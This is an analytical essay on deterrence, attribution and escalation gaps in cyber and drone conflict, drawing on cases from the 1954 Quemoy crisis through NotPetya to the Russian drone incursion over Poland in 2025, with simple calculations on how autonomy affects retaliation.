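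Cyber attacks provide many more cases. In *Why does cyber deterrence fail, and when might it succeed?* (2020), Uribe, Bonin and colleagues at Sandia placed well-known incidents on a scale of severity and found that most publicised cyber attacks fell well below the level of a use of force. They considered three explanations: attackers can't do worse, don't want to, or fear the consequences. They thought the first unlikely because so many states now have the capability. They took the second more seriously, but noted that a deniable attack should tempt weaker states in particular. They concluded by elimination that deterrence probably works at and around the threshold of armed conflict. The second explanation deserves more weight, since many attackers want money or secrets, which they wouldn't get by wrecking a power grid.

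Leaders may also respond to unreliable AI by using less of it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces will depend on its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts this capability has little reason to let machines speed up its decisions. A secure second-strike capability, which the stability-instability paradox assumes, may therefore also limit the most dangerous uses of AI. Horowitz acknowledges that little evidence exists so far.

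The optimistic case rests on a weak assumption, that clashes stay small because leaders want them to. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have 10 clashes a year and that each has a 1 per cent chance of growing into a major war. The yearly risk is a little under 10 per cent. If drones raise the number of clashes to 40 but cut the chance for each to 0.2 per cent, because nobody dies, the yearly risk falls to about 8 per cent. But if machine speed and misread intentions push the chance for each clash back up to 1 per cent, the yearly risk is about 33 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much less likely leaders are to escalate when nobody dies, which experiments have begun to test, and how often clashes escalate despite leaders' intentions.

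A victim also may not benefit from having milder options. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who cannot be sure who attacked. A more destructive means of retaliation always helps this defender, but a less destructive one can weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender then uses it in place of a harsher one. For example, if a government can answer a drone attack by shooting down a drone, its rival may expect to lose only drones.

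### Persistent engagement

Both sides of this debate assume that thresholds keep hostile acts in check. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject that assumption for cyberspace in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. They argue that interconnected networks keep states in constant contact with their adversaries, and that no advantage lasts because vulnerabilities keep appearing and disappearing. Adversaries use these conditions to make small gains that add up to a real loss of national power. A state that waits for someone to cross a threshold therefore keeps losing power while it waits.

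The alternative is persistent engagement, which US Cyber Command adopted in 2018. Its forces operate continuously, as close as possible to the source of hostile activity, so that adversaries have to shift resources from attack to defence. The command's document listed risks but did not discuss escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this omission notable and try to address it.

Fischerkeller and Harknett start from Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", a limited conflict whose bounds both sides observe. Kahn assumed that a side escalates if it fights more intensely, widens the area of fighting or draws in allies. They reply that Kahn had occasional crises in mind. They argue that when contact is constant, most moves and countermoves are interaction within an "agreed competition" rather than escalation, and conclude that fears of an escalatory spiral are unwarranted.

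The upper limit of the competition is not very well agreed, since specialists disagree about whether the best-known cyber operation crossed it. A War on the Rocks review of a book on the theory describes a tacit understanding among competitors of what behaviour is acceptable, and lists the American and Israeli destruction of Iranian centrifuges as an example of cyber competition. But Uribe and colleagues report that the legal experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare, cited the same operation as one that might qualify as a use of force.

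The theory still needs that upper limit. Its supporters accept that deterrence has a place, and in NDU Press (2023) they distinguish conventional, nuclear and cyber environments, each of which produces security differently. A later paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses objects to applying deterrence to everyday cyber activity, where threats are ambiguous and the consequences are too mild to prevent anything, and recommends keeping it for cases where it can work. Critics think even this separation is too sharp. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) calls the choice between persistent engagement and deterrence a false dichotomy. According to American officials, US cyber operations stopped Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional elections. An adversary stopped this way may conclude that another attempt isn't worth making, in which case the operations also work as deterrence.

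Of the acts in the previous section's table, persistent engagement is most useful against the AI agent that enters a government network and breaks nothing, because the victim can remove the agent and disrupt its operators without first deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. The theory is less useful for drones, because airspace has borders and rivals are not in constant contact across them. Even in cyberspace, an AI agent may not follow the tacit understanding that human operators built up over years if its instructions omit it.

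### Inferring intent from an incident

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how autonomy can undermine retaliation. Suppose that in each of 1,000 weeks there is a 2 per cent chance that one of two rivals orders an attack on the other, which makes about 20 ordered attacks in all. The leaders who order them are determined enough to attack even when they expect retaliation.

Attacks can also happen without an order. With crewed systems the chance of this is 0.1 per cent per period, or about one attack in the 1,000 periods. With autonomous systems it is 2 per cent, or about 20 attacks. The victim sees the damage but not the order, so it has to estimate the probability that an attack was ordered from how often ordered and unordered attacks occur. With crewed systems, 20 of the 21 attacks are ordered, so the probability is 95 per cent. With autonomous systems, 20 of the 40 are ordered,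 so it is 50 per cent.

Suppose that striking back at a rival who ordered nothing harms the victim three times as much as letting an ordered attack pass. If the probability of an order is *p*, holding back has an expected loss of *p* and striking back has an expected loss of 3(1 − *p*). Striking back is the better choice only when *p* is above 75 per cent. The victim therefore responds to the crewed attack but not the autonomous one, although the damage is the same and the rival is no less hostile.

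Once rivals notice that autonomous attacks go unanswered, leaders who used to hold back for fear of retaliation have a reason to order one and blame a malfunction. Ordered attacks then make up a growing share of the total. When the ordered rate reaches 6 per cent, or 60 attacks against 20 malfunctions, the probability that an attack was ordered is 75 per cent, and the victim is indifferent between retaliating and not retaliating. If enough leaders are tempted, the rate settles there, because any further rise would make retaliation worthwhile. The victim then retaliates only some of the time, just often enough to discourage more attacks.

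| Situation | Ordered attacks per 1,000 periods | Unordered attacks per 1,000 periods | Probability that an attack was ordered | Victim's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed systems | 20 | 1 | 95% | Strike back |
| Autonomous systems, before rivals adapt | 20 | 20 | 50% | Hold back |
| Autonomous systems, after rivals adapt | 60 | 20 | 75% | Indifferent |

In this example the ordered rate settles at three times the malfunction rate. Halving malfunctions to 10 would therefore halve ordered attacks, from 60 to 30. This gives a state a selfish reason to want its rival's drones to be reliable, and gives the rival a reason to leave them a little unreliable, or at least to let others think they are.

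Baliga and colleagues prove a related result in a much more general model. Their defender faces several possible attackers and retaliates against one when it is likely enough to be guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who can "hide behind" it and attack more often. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence did something like this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Alexander Wolitzky, a co-author, told MIT News that always blaming Russia and China for cyber attacks would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. In the drone example, the machine itself is the more suspicious party. An attack nobody ordered resembles what Baliga and colleagues call a false alarm, a signal of attack when nobody has attacked. They find that reducing false alarms strengthens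 deterrence.

The calculation leaves out investigation, among other things. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Waiting for evidence can prevent such mistakes, but it does not always help deterrence. Suppose there are 20 ordered attacks and five malfunctions. The probability of an order is 80 per cent, so the victim always strikes back. If investigators then find proof of an order in half of the ordered cases, the remaining incidents are 10 ordered attacks and five malfunctions. The probability of an order among these is 67 per cent, and the victim lets them all pass. It no longer punishes anyone by mistake, but an attacker now has an even chance of escaping punishment. Baliga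 and colleagues find that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence in this way. If there were 20 malfunctions instead of five, the same investigation would help, because without it the victim would never strike back.

The example leaves out reputation too. Few people will believe a government that blames its software for the sixth time in a year, which should keep the number of ordered attacks below 60. But a victim that keeps holding back may also gain a reputation that attracts new attackers. The example also assumes that the victim knows how often its rival's machines fail, which the rival has reason to hide or exaggerate.

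Finally, real governments have more than two choices. If a government responds by expelling diplomats, and a mistaken expulsion does no more harm than an unanswered attack, the required probability drops from 75 to 50 per cent. A defender can also signal its ability to retaliate before any attack happens. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) shows that in some circumstances such signalling can deter attacks even when the defender attributes them imperfectly.

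### Autonomy as a commitment device

In the inference example, autonomy is a source of doubt, but some theorists think it could make threats more believable. A threat to defend one's own country is already easy to believe. Schelling wrote that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking whether this was the right policy. Going to war over Poland was a different kind of decision, and a threat to go to war over a drone would be even harder to believe. A leader can make such a threat more credible by giving up the choice, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Ordering a machine to retaliate could have this effect because the machine would not reconsider.

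The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch process with a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO struck his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The first experiment surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage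 points higher than the others did, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it.

The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. In the third, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in each, yet were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify backing down.

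There is some evidence that automation can make a threat more effective, but the mechanism is unclear, because the people with the most political experience did not find the automated threat more credible. The experiments also made Putin's threat easier to believe than most real threats would be. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. Real adversaries will rarely know that much and may not even know whether a drone is autonomous, and a commitment they don't know about can't deter them.

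Another problem with automatic retaliation for intermediate actions is that it also answers malfunctions. In the invented example with autonomous systems, suppose the victim could bind itself to answer every incident. Ordered attacks would stay at 20 instead of rising to 60, but the victim would strike back wrongly 20 times. If each unanswered attack counts as a loss of one unit, those mistakes add up to a loss of 60 units. A victim that kept its freedom and held back would also lose 60 units, because it would leave 60 ordered attacks unanswered. The bound victim therefore does better, since it loses the same amount through its responses and suffers 40 fewer attacks, but only if none of the 20 mistaken reprisals starts a war. Baliga and colleagues also find that committing in advance helps a defender, but they do not recommend answering everything more harshly. After the most ambiguous attacks,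 the best commitment may be to retaliate less.

A government would also find it hard to use the same machines both to commit itself to a response in advance and to deny responsibility for it afterwards. If it announces that its border drones will fire on any intruder, everyone knows that it chose the rule, so it cannot call it a malfunction when they shoot down a neighbour's aircraft that has crossed the border. It could still try that excuse if the drones fired into the neighbour's territory.

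## Historical cases of doctrine that missed intermediate actions

In January 1954 the United States tried to deter many kinds of attack with a single threat of massive retaliation. Within eight months, Chinese artillery was shelling an island that the threat did not clearly cover. Governments faced similar problems in four more recent cases, in Estonia, Crimea, Hollywood and the world's computer networks, where their declarations did not fit what had happened.

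### Massive retaliation and the Taiwan Strait

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, described the budget problem behind the policy that became known as massive retaliation. In a speech published as *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) put American security spending at over $50 billion a year and the projected deficit for 1954 at $11 billion. Meeting every attack where it occurred would have meant preparing to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new. The administration had instead decided to rely mainly on its capacity "to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Dulles compared this to a town where people lock their doors and trust the police to punish burglars instead of posting an armed guard in every home.

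Dulles conceded that there might be setbacks in some places but expected them to be temporary and local, so he knew about the severity gap and thought the country could tolerate it. But he did not say which losses he would accept, and his colleagues soon disagreed about what he had meant. *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique from March 1954, noted that Eisenhower had denied the doctrine was new, while Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had tried to explain it and "ended by explaining it away".

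The strategist William Kaufmann thought the threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter limited moves. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a Columbia University history thesis on Kaufmann's career, quotes a test he proposed in an essay soon after the Korean War. The enemy must believe that the defender can act, that the attacker would then lose more than it stood to gain, and that the defender would in fact act. The United States had just fought in Korea for three years without using nuclear weapons, so an adversary planning something smaller than the invasion of South Korea could expect the same restraint. Kaufmann wanted stronger conventional forces, and later argued that "a hundred Koreas" would be cheaper than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

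The test came on 3 September 1954, when Communist China began shelling Quemoy. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, based about a hundred miles away on Taiwan, held the island, which lies two miles off the Chinese mainland. The US Seventh Fleet had orders to protect Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but the orders did not mention Quemoy.

Nine days later, Eisenhower and his advisers met in Denver. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) shows how little the doctrine helped them. Radford said that American forces could not defend Quemoy without attacking the mainland. Eisenhower replied that this would be war and that Congress would have to authorise it. He also worried that if the Communists could tie down American forces "by making faces and raising hell", they would do it everywhere. Dulles saw an overwhelming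 case on either side and called the choice "a horrible dilemma". He suggested asking the UN Security Council to freeze the situation.

Vice President Nixon preferred to keep the Communists guessing, and the administration more or less did so. A defence treaty signed in December covered Taiwan and the Pescadores but left unclear whether the United States would defend the offshore islands. In January 1955, Chinese forces captured Ichiang, a small Nationalist-held island near the Tachens. The United States persuaded Chiang to evacuate the Tachens by privately promising to defend two other island groups, Quemoy and Matsu. Congress then gave Eisenhower broad authority to fight for Taiwan and related positions. According to Bevin Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, Dulles had decided it was best "not to nail the flag to the mast" by naming the islands in public.

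The ambiguity alarmed America's allies too. Andrew Kelly's *A Horrible Dilemma in the Taiwan Straits* describes how Britain and Australia feared being drawn into a war over islands they considered worthless. New Zealand's ambassador in Washington called the treaty and the deliberate uncertainty about the islands the "two worst courses of action".

By March, Dulles thought there was at least an even chance that the United States would have to fight in the area. He told the National Security Council that only atomic weapons would be effective against mainland airfields, railways and guns, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Radford agreed, and said that the whole American military structure rested on the assumption that the United States would use them. There were too few air bases for a conventional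 campaign. But Dulles feared that public opinion might rule atomic weapons out. The policy was meant to let the United States choose how to respond, but it had left very few options suited to a dispute over a small island.

The crisis eased in April, when Chinese premier Zhou Enlai offered to negotiate. *The Taiwan Straits Crises*, a State Department history, lists Soviet pressure, fear of war with the United States and domestic politics as possible reasons, without choosing among them. If fear of war was the reason, the ambiguity may have helped. China resumed the shelling in 1958, and the two sides eventually began bombarding each other's garrisons on alternate days, which they continued for twenty years.

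China gained the Tachens without a wider war, so this was mostly coercion without escalation. But the gap in doctrine also brought the United States closer to using nuclear weapons, because its planners had prepared few other options. The shelling resembles a drone raid on a remote outpost because both are limited attacks on minor possessions, which make a huge threat hard to believe. The comparison fails on intent, since everyone knew who was firing at Quemoy and China had openly declared that it wanted Taiwan.

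### Flexible response

NATO took much longer than Kaufmann to abandon massive retaliation. According to NATO's historian Gregory Pedlow, its 1957 strategy allowed conventional forces to deal with infiltrations, incursions and "hostile local actions". But if the Soviets tried to prolong or widen such an incident, NATO would use every weapon it had, and the strategy explicitly ruled out limited war with the Soviets. The Dutch representative found this "too categorical" but approved the text after reserving the right to ask for a revision.

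Ministers adopted the replacement, flexible response, in December 1967. NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) provides for three kinds of response. Direct defence means defeating an attack at the level the enemy has chosen, which leaves the enemy to decide whether to escalate. Deliberate escalation means raising the stakes in steps, for example by opening another front or by using a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. The third is a general nuclear response. The allies still wanted their response to be unpredictable, but the uncertainty was now mainly about its form. Under massive retaliation, an attacker making a small move could reasonably doubt that the allies would respond at all.

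Kaufmann's objection was thirteen years old by then, and it probably wasn't the main reason for the change. *The Great Strategy Debate*, Kugler's RAND history, stresses that the Soviet Union was acquiring a nuclear force that could survive an American attack. That made massive retaliation hard to believe even as a response to a large war.

Flexible response also offered less protection against the mildest hostile acts. An annex to the 1967 strategy defined covert actions as non-nuclear operations designed to "conceal the identity of, or permit denial by, the sponsor". NATO expected each country's own armed forces and security services to deal with most of them.

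### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, Russia protested, and for about three weeks floods of junk traffic disrupted the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks. Much of the traffic came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose owners usually did not know they were taking part. Volunteers added to it by following instructions posted on Russian-language forums.

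NATO leaders had promised in 2002 to strengthen their defences against cyber attacks, but had not said that such an attack could count as an armed attack. Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, told the Guardian that no NATO defence minister would yet call a cyber attack a clear military action. Estonian banks and network operators improvised, blocking traffic from abroad to keep services running for people inside the country. Prosecutors asked Russia to help trace suspects there, and Russia refused. An Estonian court eventually fined one student living in Estonia.

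Closing the category gap that Aaviksoo described would not have settled much. The websites recovered, and nobody proved that the Russian government had ordered the attacks, so an Article 5 claim would probably still have failed on severity and intent. The attacks did not coerce Estonia into putting the memorial back. The gap mainly caused delay. NATO adopted a cyber defence policy in 2008 but did not declare that a cyber attack could lead to the invocation of Article 5 until its Wales summit in 2014.

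A botnet is similar to a group of AI agents on rented servers, since machines in many countries do the work and most of their owners are innocent. But the traffic aimed at Estonia was crude, and blocking foreign addresses stopped a lot of it. Blocking addresses would be less effective against an agent that looks for another way in. The attackers' motive was also easy to guess, because the attacks began during a bitter dispute over a statue. An AI agent that disables a port while doing something else may leave no such clue about its motive.

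### Crimea, 2014

The weakness of the commitments to Ukraine probably mattered more in Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea than the soldiers' missing insignia, which accounts often emphasize. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The three governments promised to seek Security Council help if an aggressor used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but in other cases they promised only to consult. Ukraine was also not a member of NATO.

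On 27 February 2014, armed men in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea's parliament, and others soon surrounded Ukrainian bases. President Putin said on 4 March that they were local self-defence units and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. An existing agreement allowed Russia to keep up to 25,000 troops at its naval base in Crimea, so the mere presence of Russian soldiers did not prove an invasion. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. A month later, Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence units.

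Ukraine's leaders knew that the soldiers were Russian. The record of their security council's meeting on 28 February, which Ukraine released in 2016, shows them discussing a Russian operation. The acting president proposed martial law and was the only one to vote for it. His defence minister said that the army could gather only about 5,000 combat-ready troops from the whole country. Military weakness and fear of a full invasion explain Ukraine's restraint better than doubt about who the soldiers were. Putin's denial was more useful abroad, because it gave governments that did not want to act a reason to wait.

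Russia's coercion in Crimea in 2014 succeeded with few deaths. The conflict then escalated, and by April armed groups with Russian support were seizing towns in eastern Ukraine. It is unclear how much the easy success in Crimea contributed, but it can hardly have discouraged Moscow.

NATO's 1967 definition of covert action closely fits the operation, so the alliance had long had a term for this kind of act. In 2015, the head of Estonia's armed forces, Riho Terras, told the Financial Times that the response to unmarked soldiers should be to shoot the first one to appear. At their 2016 summit in Warsaw, NATO leaders declared that they could invoke Article 5 in response to hybrid warfare.

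Terras's rule would also work against unmarked drones, and a mistake would do less harm because nobody is aboard. But Crimea is a poor guide to AI systems that act without orders, because Putin's denial was a lie that evidence could expose.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

North Korea had declared a threshold before hackers attacked Sony Pictures. In June 2014 its foreign ministry called the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, an act of war and promised a merciless response. American policy was vaguer. The Obama administration's 2011 *International Strategy for Cyberspace* reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by any necessary means, including military ones, but did not say which acts would qualify.

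In November the hackers wiped thousands of Sony's computers and published its emails, salary records and unreleased films. They then threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*. The largest American chains dropped it, and Sony cancelled the release. On 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack became public, the FBI blamed North Korea.

President Obama said that the United States would respond "proportionally" and at a place and time of its choosing. The wording about place and time closely resembles Dulles's, but Dulles wanted attackers to fear a response far larger than the attack. When CNN asked Obama whether the hack was an act of war, he said no and called it costly "cyber vandalism". Senator John McCain objected that it was a new form of warfare.

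In January 2015 the Obama administration imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals. In April, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for any serious cyber attack. The order gave the government a ready response to intermediate actions without changing the threshold for using force.

The hack coerced Sony without leading to escalation, but it only partly worked. After Obama publicly criticised Sony for cancelling the film's release, the company released it online and in a few hundred cinemas. The severity gap may have helped to contain the dispute, because no earlier promise obliged Obama to treat the attack as war, so he could describe it in milder terms and respond accordingly.

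A president could do the same after an AI agent wiped a company's computers. But a stray agent would not provide the evidence of intent that Obama had, which was that the hackers had made demands and a government had complained about the film months earlier.

### NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware, known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and spread far beyond Ukraine within hours. It disrupted port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, crippled computers at the drug maker Merck, and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

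By then NATO had closed the category gap for cyber attacks, but nobody invoked Article 5. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and American sanctions followed in March 2018. By calling the attack reckless, the White House could blame Russia even for harm it might not have intended. Russia had chosen to attack Ukraine, but nobody had shown that it had chosen to attack Maersk. The severity and intent gaps delayed the response and probably made it milder, but there is little sign that they caused escalation.

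NotPetya's spread also bears on what Uribe and colleagues call deterrence by entanglement, in which an attacker holds back because the attack would hurt its own side too. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, but the prospect of such damage could deter only an attacker who expected the malware to spread that far.

Courts in New Jersey had to decide whether the NotPetya cyber attack was a warlike act, a question governments had left open. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers argued that NotPetya was a hostile act by Russia, so the exclusion applied. Merck replied that the words referred to armed force. A trial judge sided with Merck, noting that the insurers knew states carried out cyber attacks and had not changed their wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that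 the exclusion required military action and did not cover this attack on a company outside the conflict. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

These rulings are a weak guide to Article 5, because courts read exclusions in insurance policies narrowly. But insurers, like governments, had to apply old wording to a new kind of act, and they had a stronger reason to fix the wording because they need to know what they are selling, while governments often prefer to keep an attacker guessing. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023 had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the parties would attribute an attack. This threshold is still vague, but it is more specific than anything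 NATO has declared about severity.

NotPetya is the closest of the five cases to AI-enabled action, because the software spread harm without anyone directing each step. It followed fixed code, though, so analysts who obtained a copy could work out how it spread. An AI agent's route depends on its instructions and on what it encounters, so a copy may not behave the same way twice. The available legal defense would also differ. Someone released NotPetya on purpose, so Russia could at most claim that it had spread further than intended, whereas the operator of a stray agent could claim that there had been no attack.

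### Missing cases

These cases are famous because they went badly for someone, so they cannot show how often a gap in doctrine leads to a crisis. Suppose 10 out of 200 intermediate actions cause a crisis, and historians record all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 190. Half of the recorded cases would then involve a crisis, although the true rate is 5 per cent. The record is also incomplete because governments and companies keep quiet about intrusions that embarrassed them or that they decided to ignore.

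Lists of intermediate actions are also biased in the other direction, because people remember an incident that led to war as part of the war. In August 1964, American officials believed North Vietnamese boats had attacked two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, two days after a real attack on one of them. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force, much as it had given Eisenhower over Taiwan. A historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded the second attack had never happened. Leaving Tonkin off the list makes doubtful incidents look safer than they are.

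The surviving records are also more complete for defenders than for attackers. Historians can read what Eisenhower's advisers and Ukraine's security council said in private, but they know much less about the discussions in Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang. It is therefore easier to show how defenders struggled with a gap than to establish whether attackers had noticed it.

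## Drone incidents from 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, governments repeatedly had to decide how to respond to incidents involving drones. In some, one country brought down another's drone, as Iran and Russia did with American surveillance aircraft. In others, drones were used to attack or to enter places without permission. Most of the governments that suffered these acts responded with less force than they could have used.

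Two common readings of this record are that leaders held back because nobody had died, and that each unanswered act made the next one easier. Both could be true, but the first suggests letting small incidents pass, while the second suggests answering them early.

### The Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz, 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Two weeks earlier, Houthi fighters in Yemen had shot down a smaller American drone. The United States blamed that loss partly on Iranian help but announced no reprisal.

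President Trump's first comments gave Iran a way to avoid escalation. He said he found it hard to believe that the shootdown was intentional, and that it would have made a big difference if a pilot had been aboard. That evening the military prepared to strike three Iranian sites, but Trump called the strike off. He wrote the next day that a general had told him 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". John Bolton, his national security adviser at the time, later disputed the estimate. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader instead, and American newspapers reported a cyber attack on Iranian military computers.

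A Revolutionary Guards commander said that Iran had held back too, choosing not to fire at an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard that had been flying near the drone. He had an obvious reason to present Iran as merciful, but his claim suggests that both governments saw a crew's presence as the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling described.

Events six months later also support the restraint reading. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia, bombed it two days later, and killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January. Iran answered with ballistic missiles that injured more than 100 American troops but killed none, and Trump did not strike back. The comparison is imperfect because the militia's supporters had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad before Soleimani's death. The United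 States had also come close to killing Iranians over a drone in June, so the absence of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

### The Reaper over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over international waters in the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone several times before one of them hit its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had flown into an area closed for the war in Ukraine and lost control while manoeuvring.

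American video showed a fighter spraying fuel as it passed the drone, and then the drone's damaged propeller. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the aggressive interception was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. Three days after the collision, Russia's defence minister gave the pilots awards, which did little to discourage other pilots from doing the same thing.

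The two countries' agreement on encounters at sea did not cover the drone, so the United States summoned the Russian ambassador, and Milley and the defence secretary telephoned their Russian counterparts. The defence secretary promised that American aircraft would keep flying wherever international law allowed. The flights continued, but CNN soon reported that the drones were staying farther south, away from Crimea. In July the Pentagon said that Russian fighters over Syria had damaged two more Reapers with flares.

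This case fits the erosion reading better than the Global Hawk case does. Russia faced almost no consequences, the drones moved away, and its pilots did something similar again within months. However, the later acts were no more serious than the first, so they are not evidence of escalation.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps, and Pakistan shot down some of the Indian aircraft involved. Both countries then used drones against each other.

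On 8 May 2025, India used drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and Pakistan said it had shot down 25 of them. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones over 36 places that night, probably to test Indian air defences and gather intelligence. Nobody has independently confirmed either side's figures. On 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan struck Indian bases, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire.

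The drones let both governments keep fighting without risking pilots, but this lasted less than three days. The drones may have hastened the missile strikes, because destroying a radar makes it easier to attack whatever the radar protects. People had been dying since the start of the crisis, so the case is not evidence of how leaders behave when they lose only machines. It does suggest that drones can add a step to the escalation ladder without preventing further escalation.

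### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The service said the drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten of those. Some of the aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack at least came close to meeting a condition for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine, which covers attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. However, Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and could reasonably conclude that the attack did not meet that condition.

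Trump said Putin had told him by telephone that Russia would have to respond. In televised remarks the same day, Putin talked about explosions at railway bridges that had killed seven people and did not mention the bombers. On 6 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine and called the attack an answer to "terrorist acts". Russia had launched similar attacks before, so it is hard to say how much of this one was retaliation.

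Russia reported no deaths at the bases, but the risks of nuclear use are probably a better explanation for its restraint. Ukrainian drones had killed Russian servicemen at a bomber base in December 2022, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons then either.

Ukraine seems to have gradually eroded Russia's deterrence threshold. It attacked bomber bases in 2022, an early-warning radar in 2024 and then the bombers themselves on a much larger scale. After each attack, the next one must have looked safer. So far Ukraine has judged the risk correctly, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether further escalation would cross a firmer threshold.

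### The drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland, mostly from Belarus. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives Prime Minister Donald Tusk's count of 21, while *Russia's drone incursions* (FIIA, 2025), a comment from a Finnish research institute, cites reports of 19. Earlier incursions had involved one or two drones. Some of the September drones reached Elbląg, near the Baltic coast, and the area around Łódź in central Poland.

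Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down at least three of the drones. German Patriot batteries, Italian radar aircraft and a NATO tanker plane also took part. According to FIIA, NATO countries had until then only complained publicly about such airspace violations. Nobody was hurt, and the drones' wreckage did little harm. A missile that a NATO fighter had fired at the drones probably caused the damage to a house near Lublin.

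Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, which requires no finding about intent. On 12 September, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to move aircraft and ground-based defences along its eastern flank wherever they were most needed. NATO did not strike back at Russia or call the incursion an armed attack. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" regardless of Russia's intent, the same word the White House had used for NotPetya.

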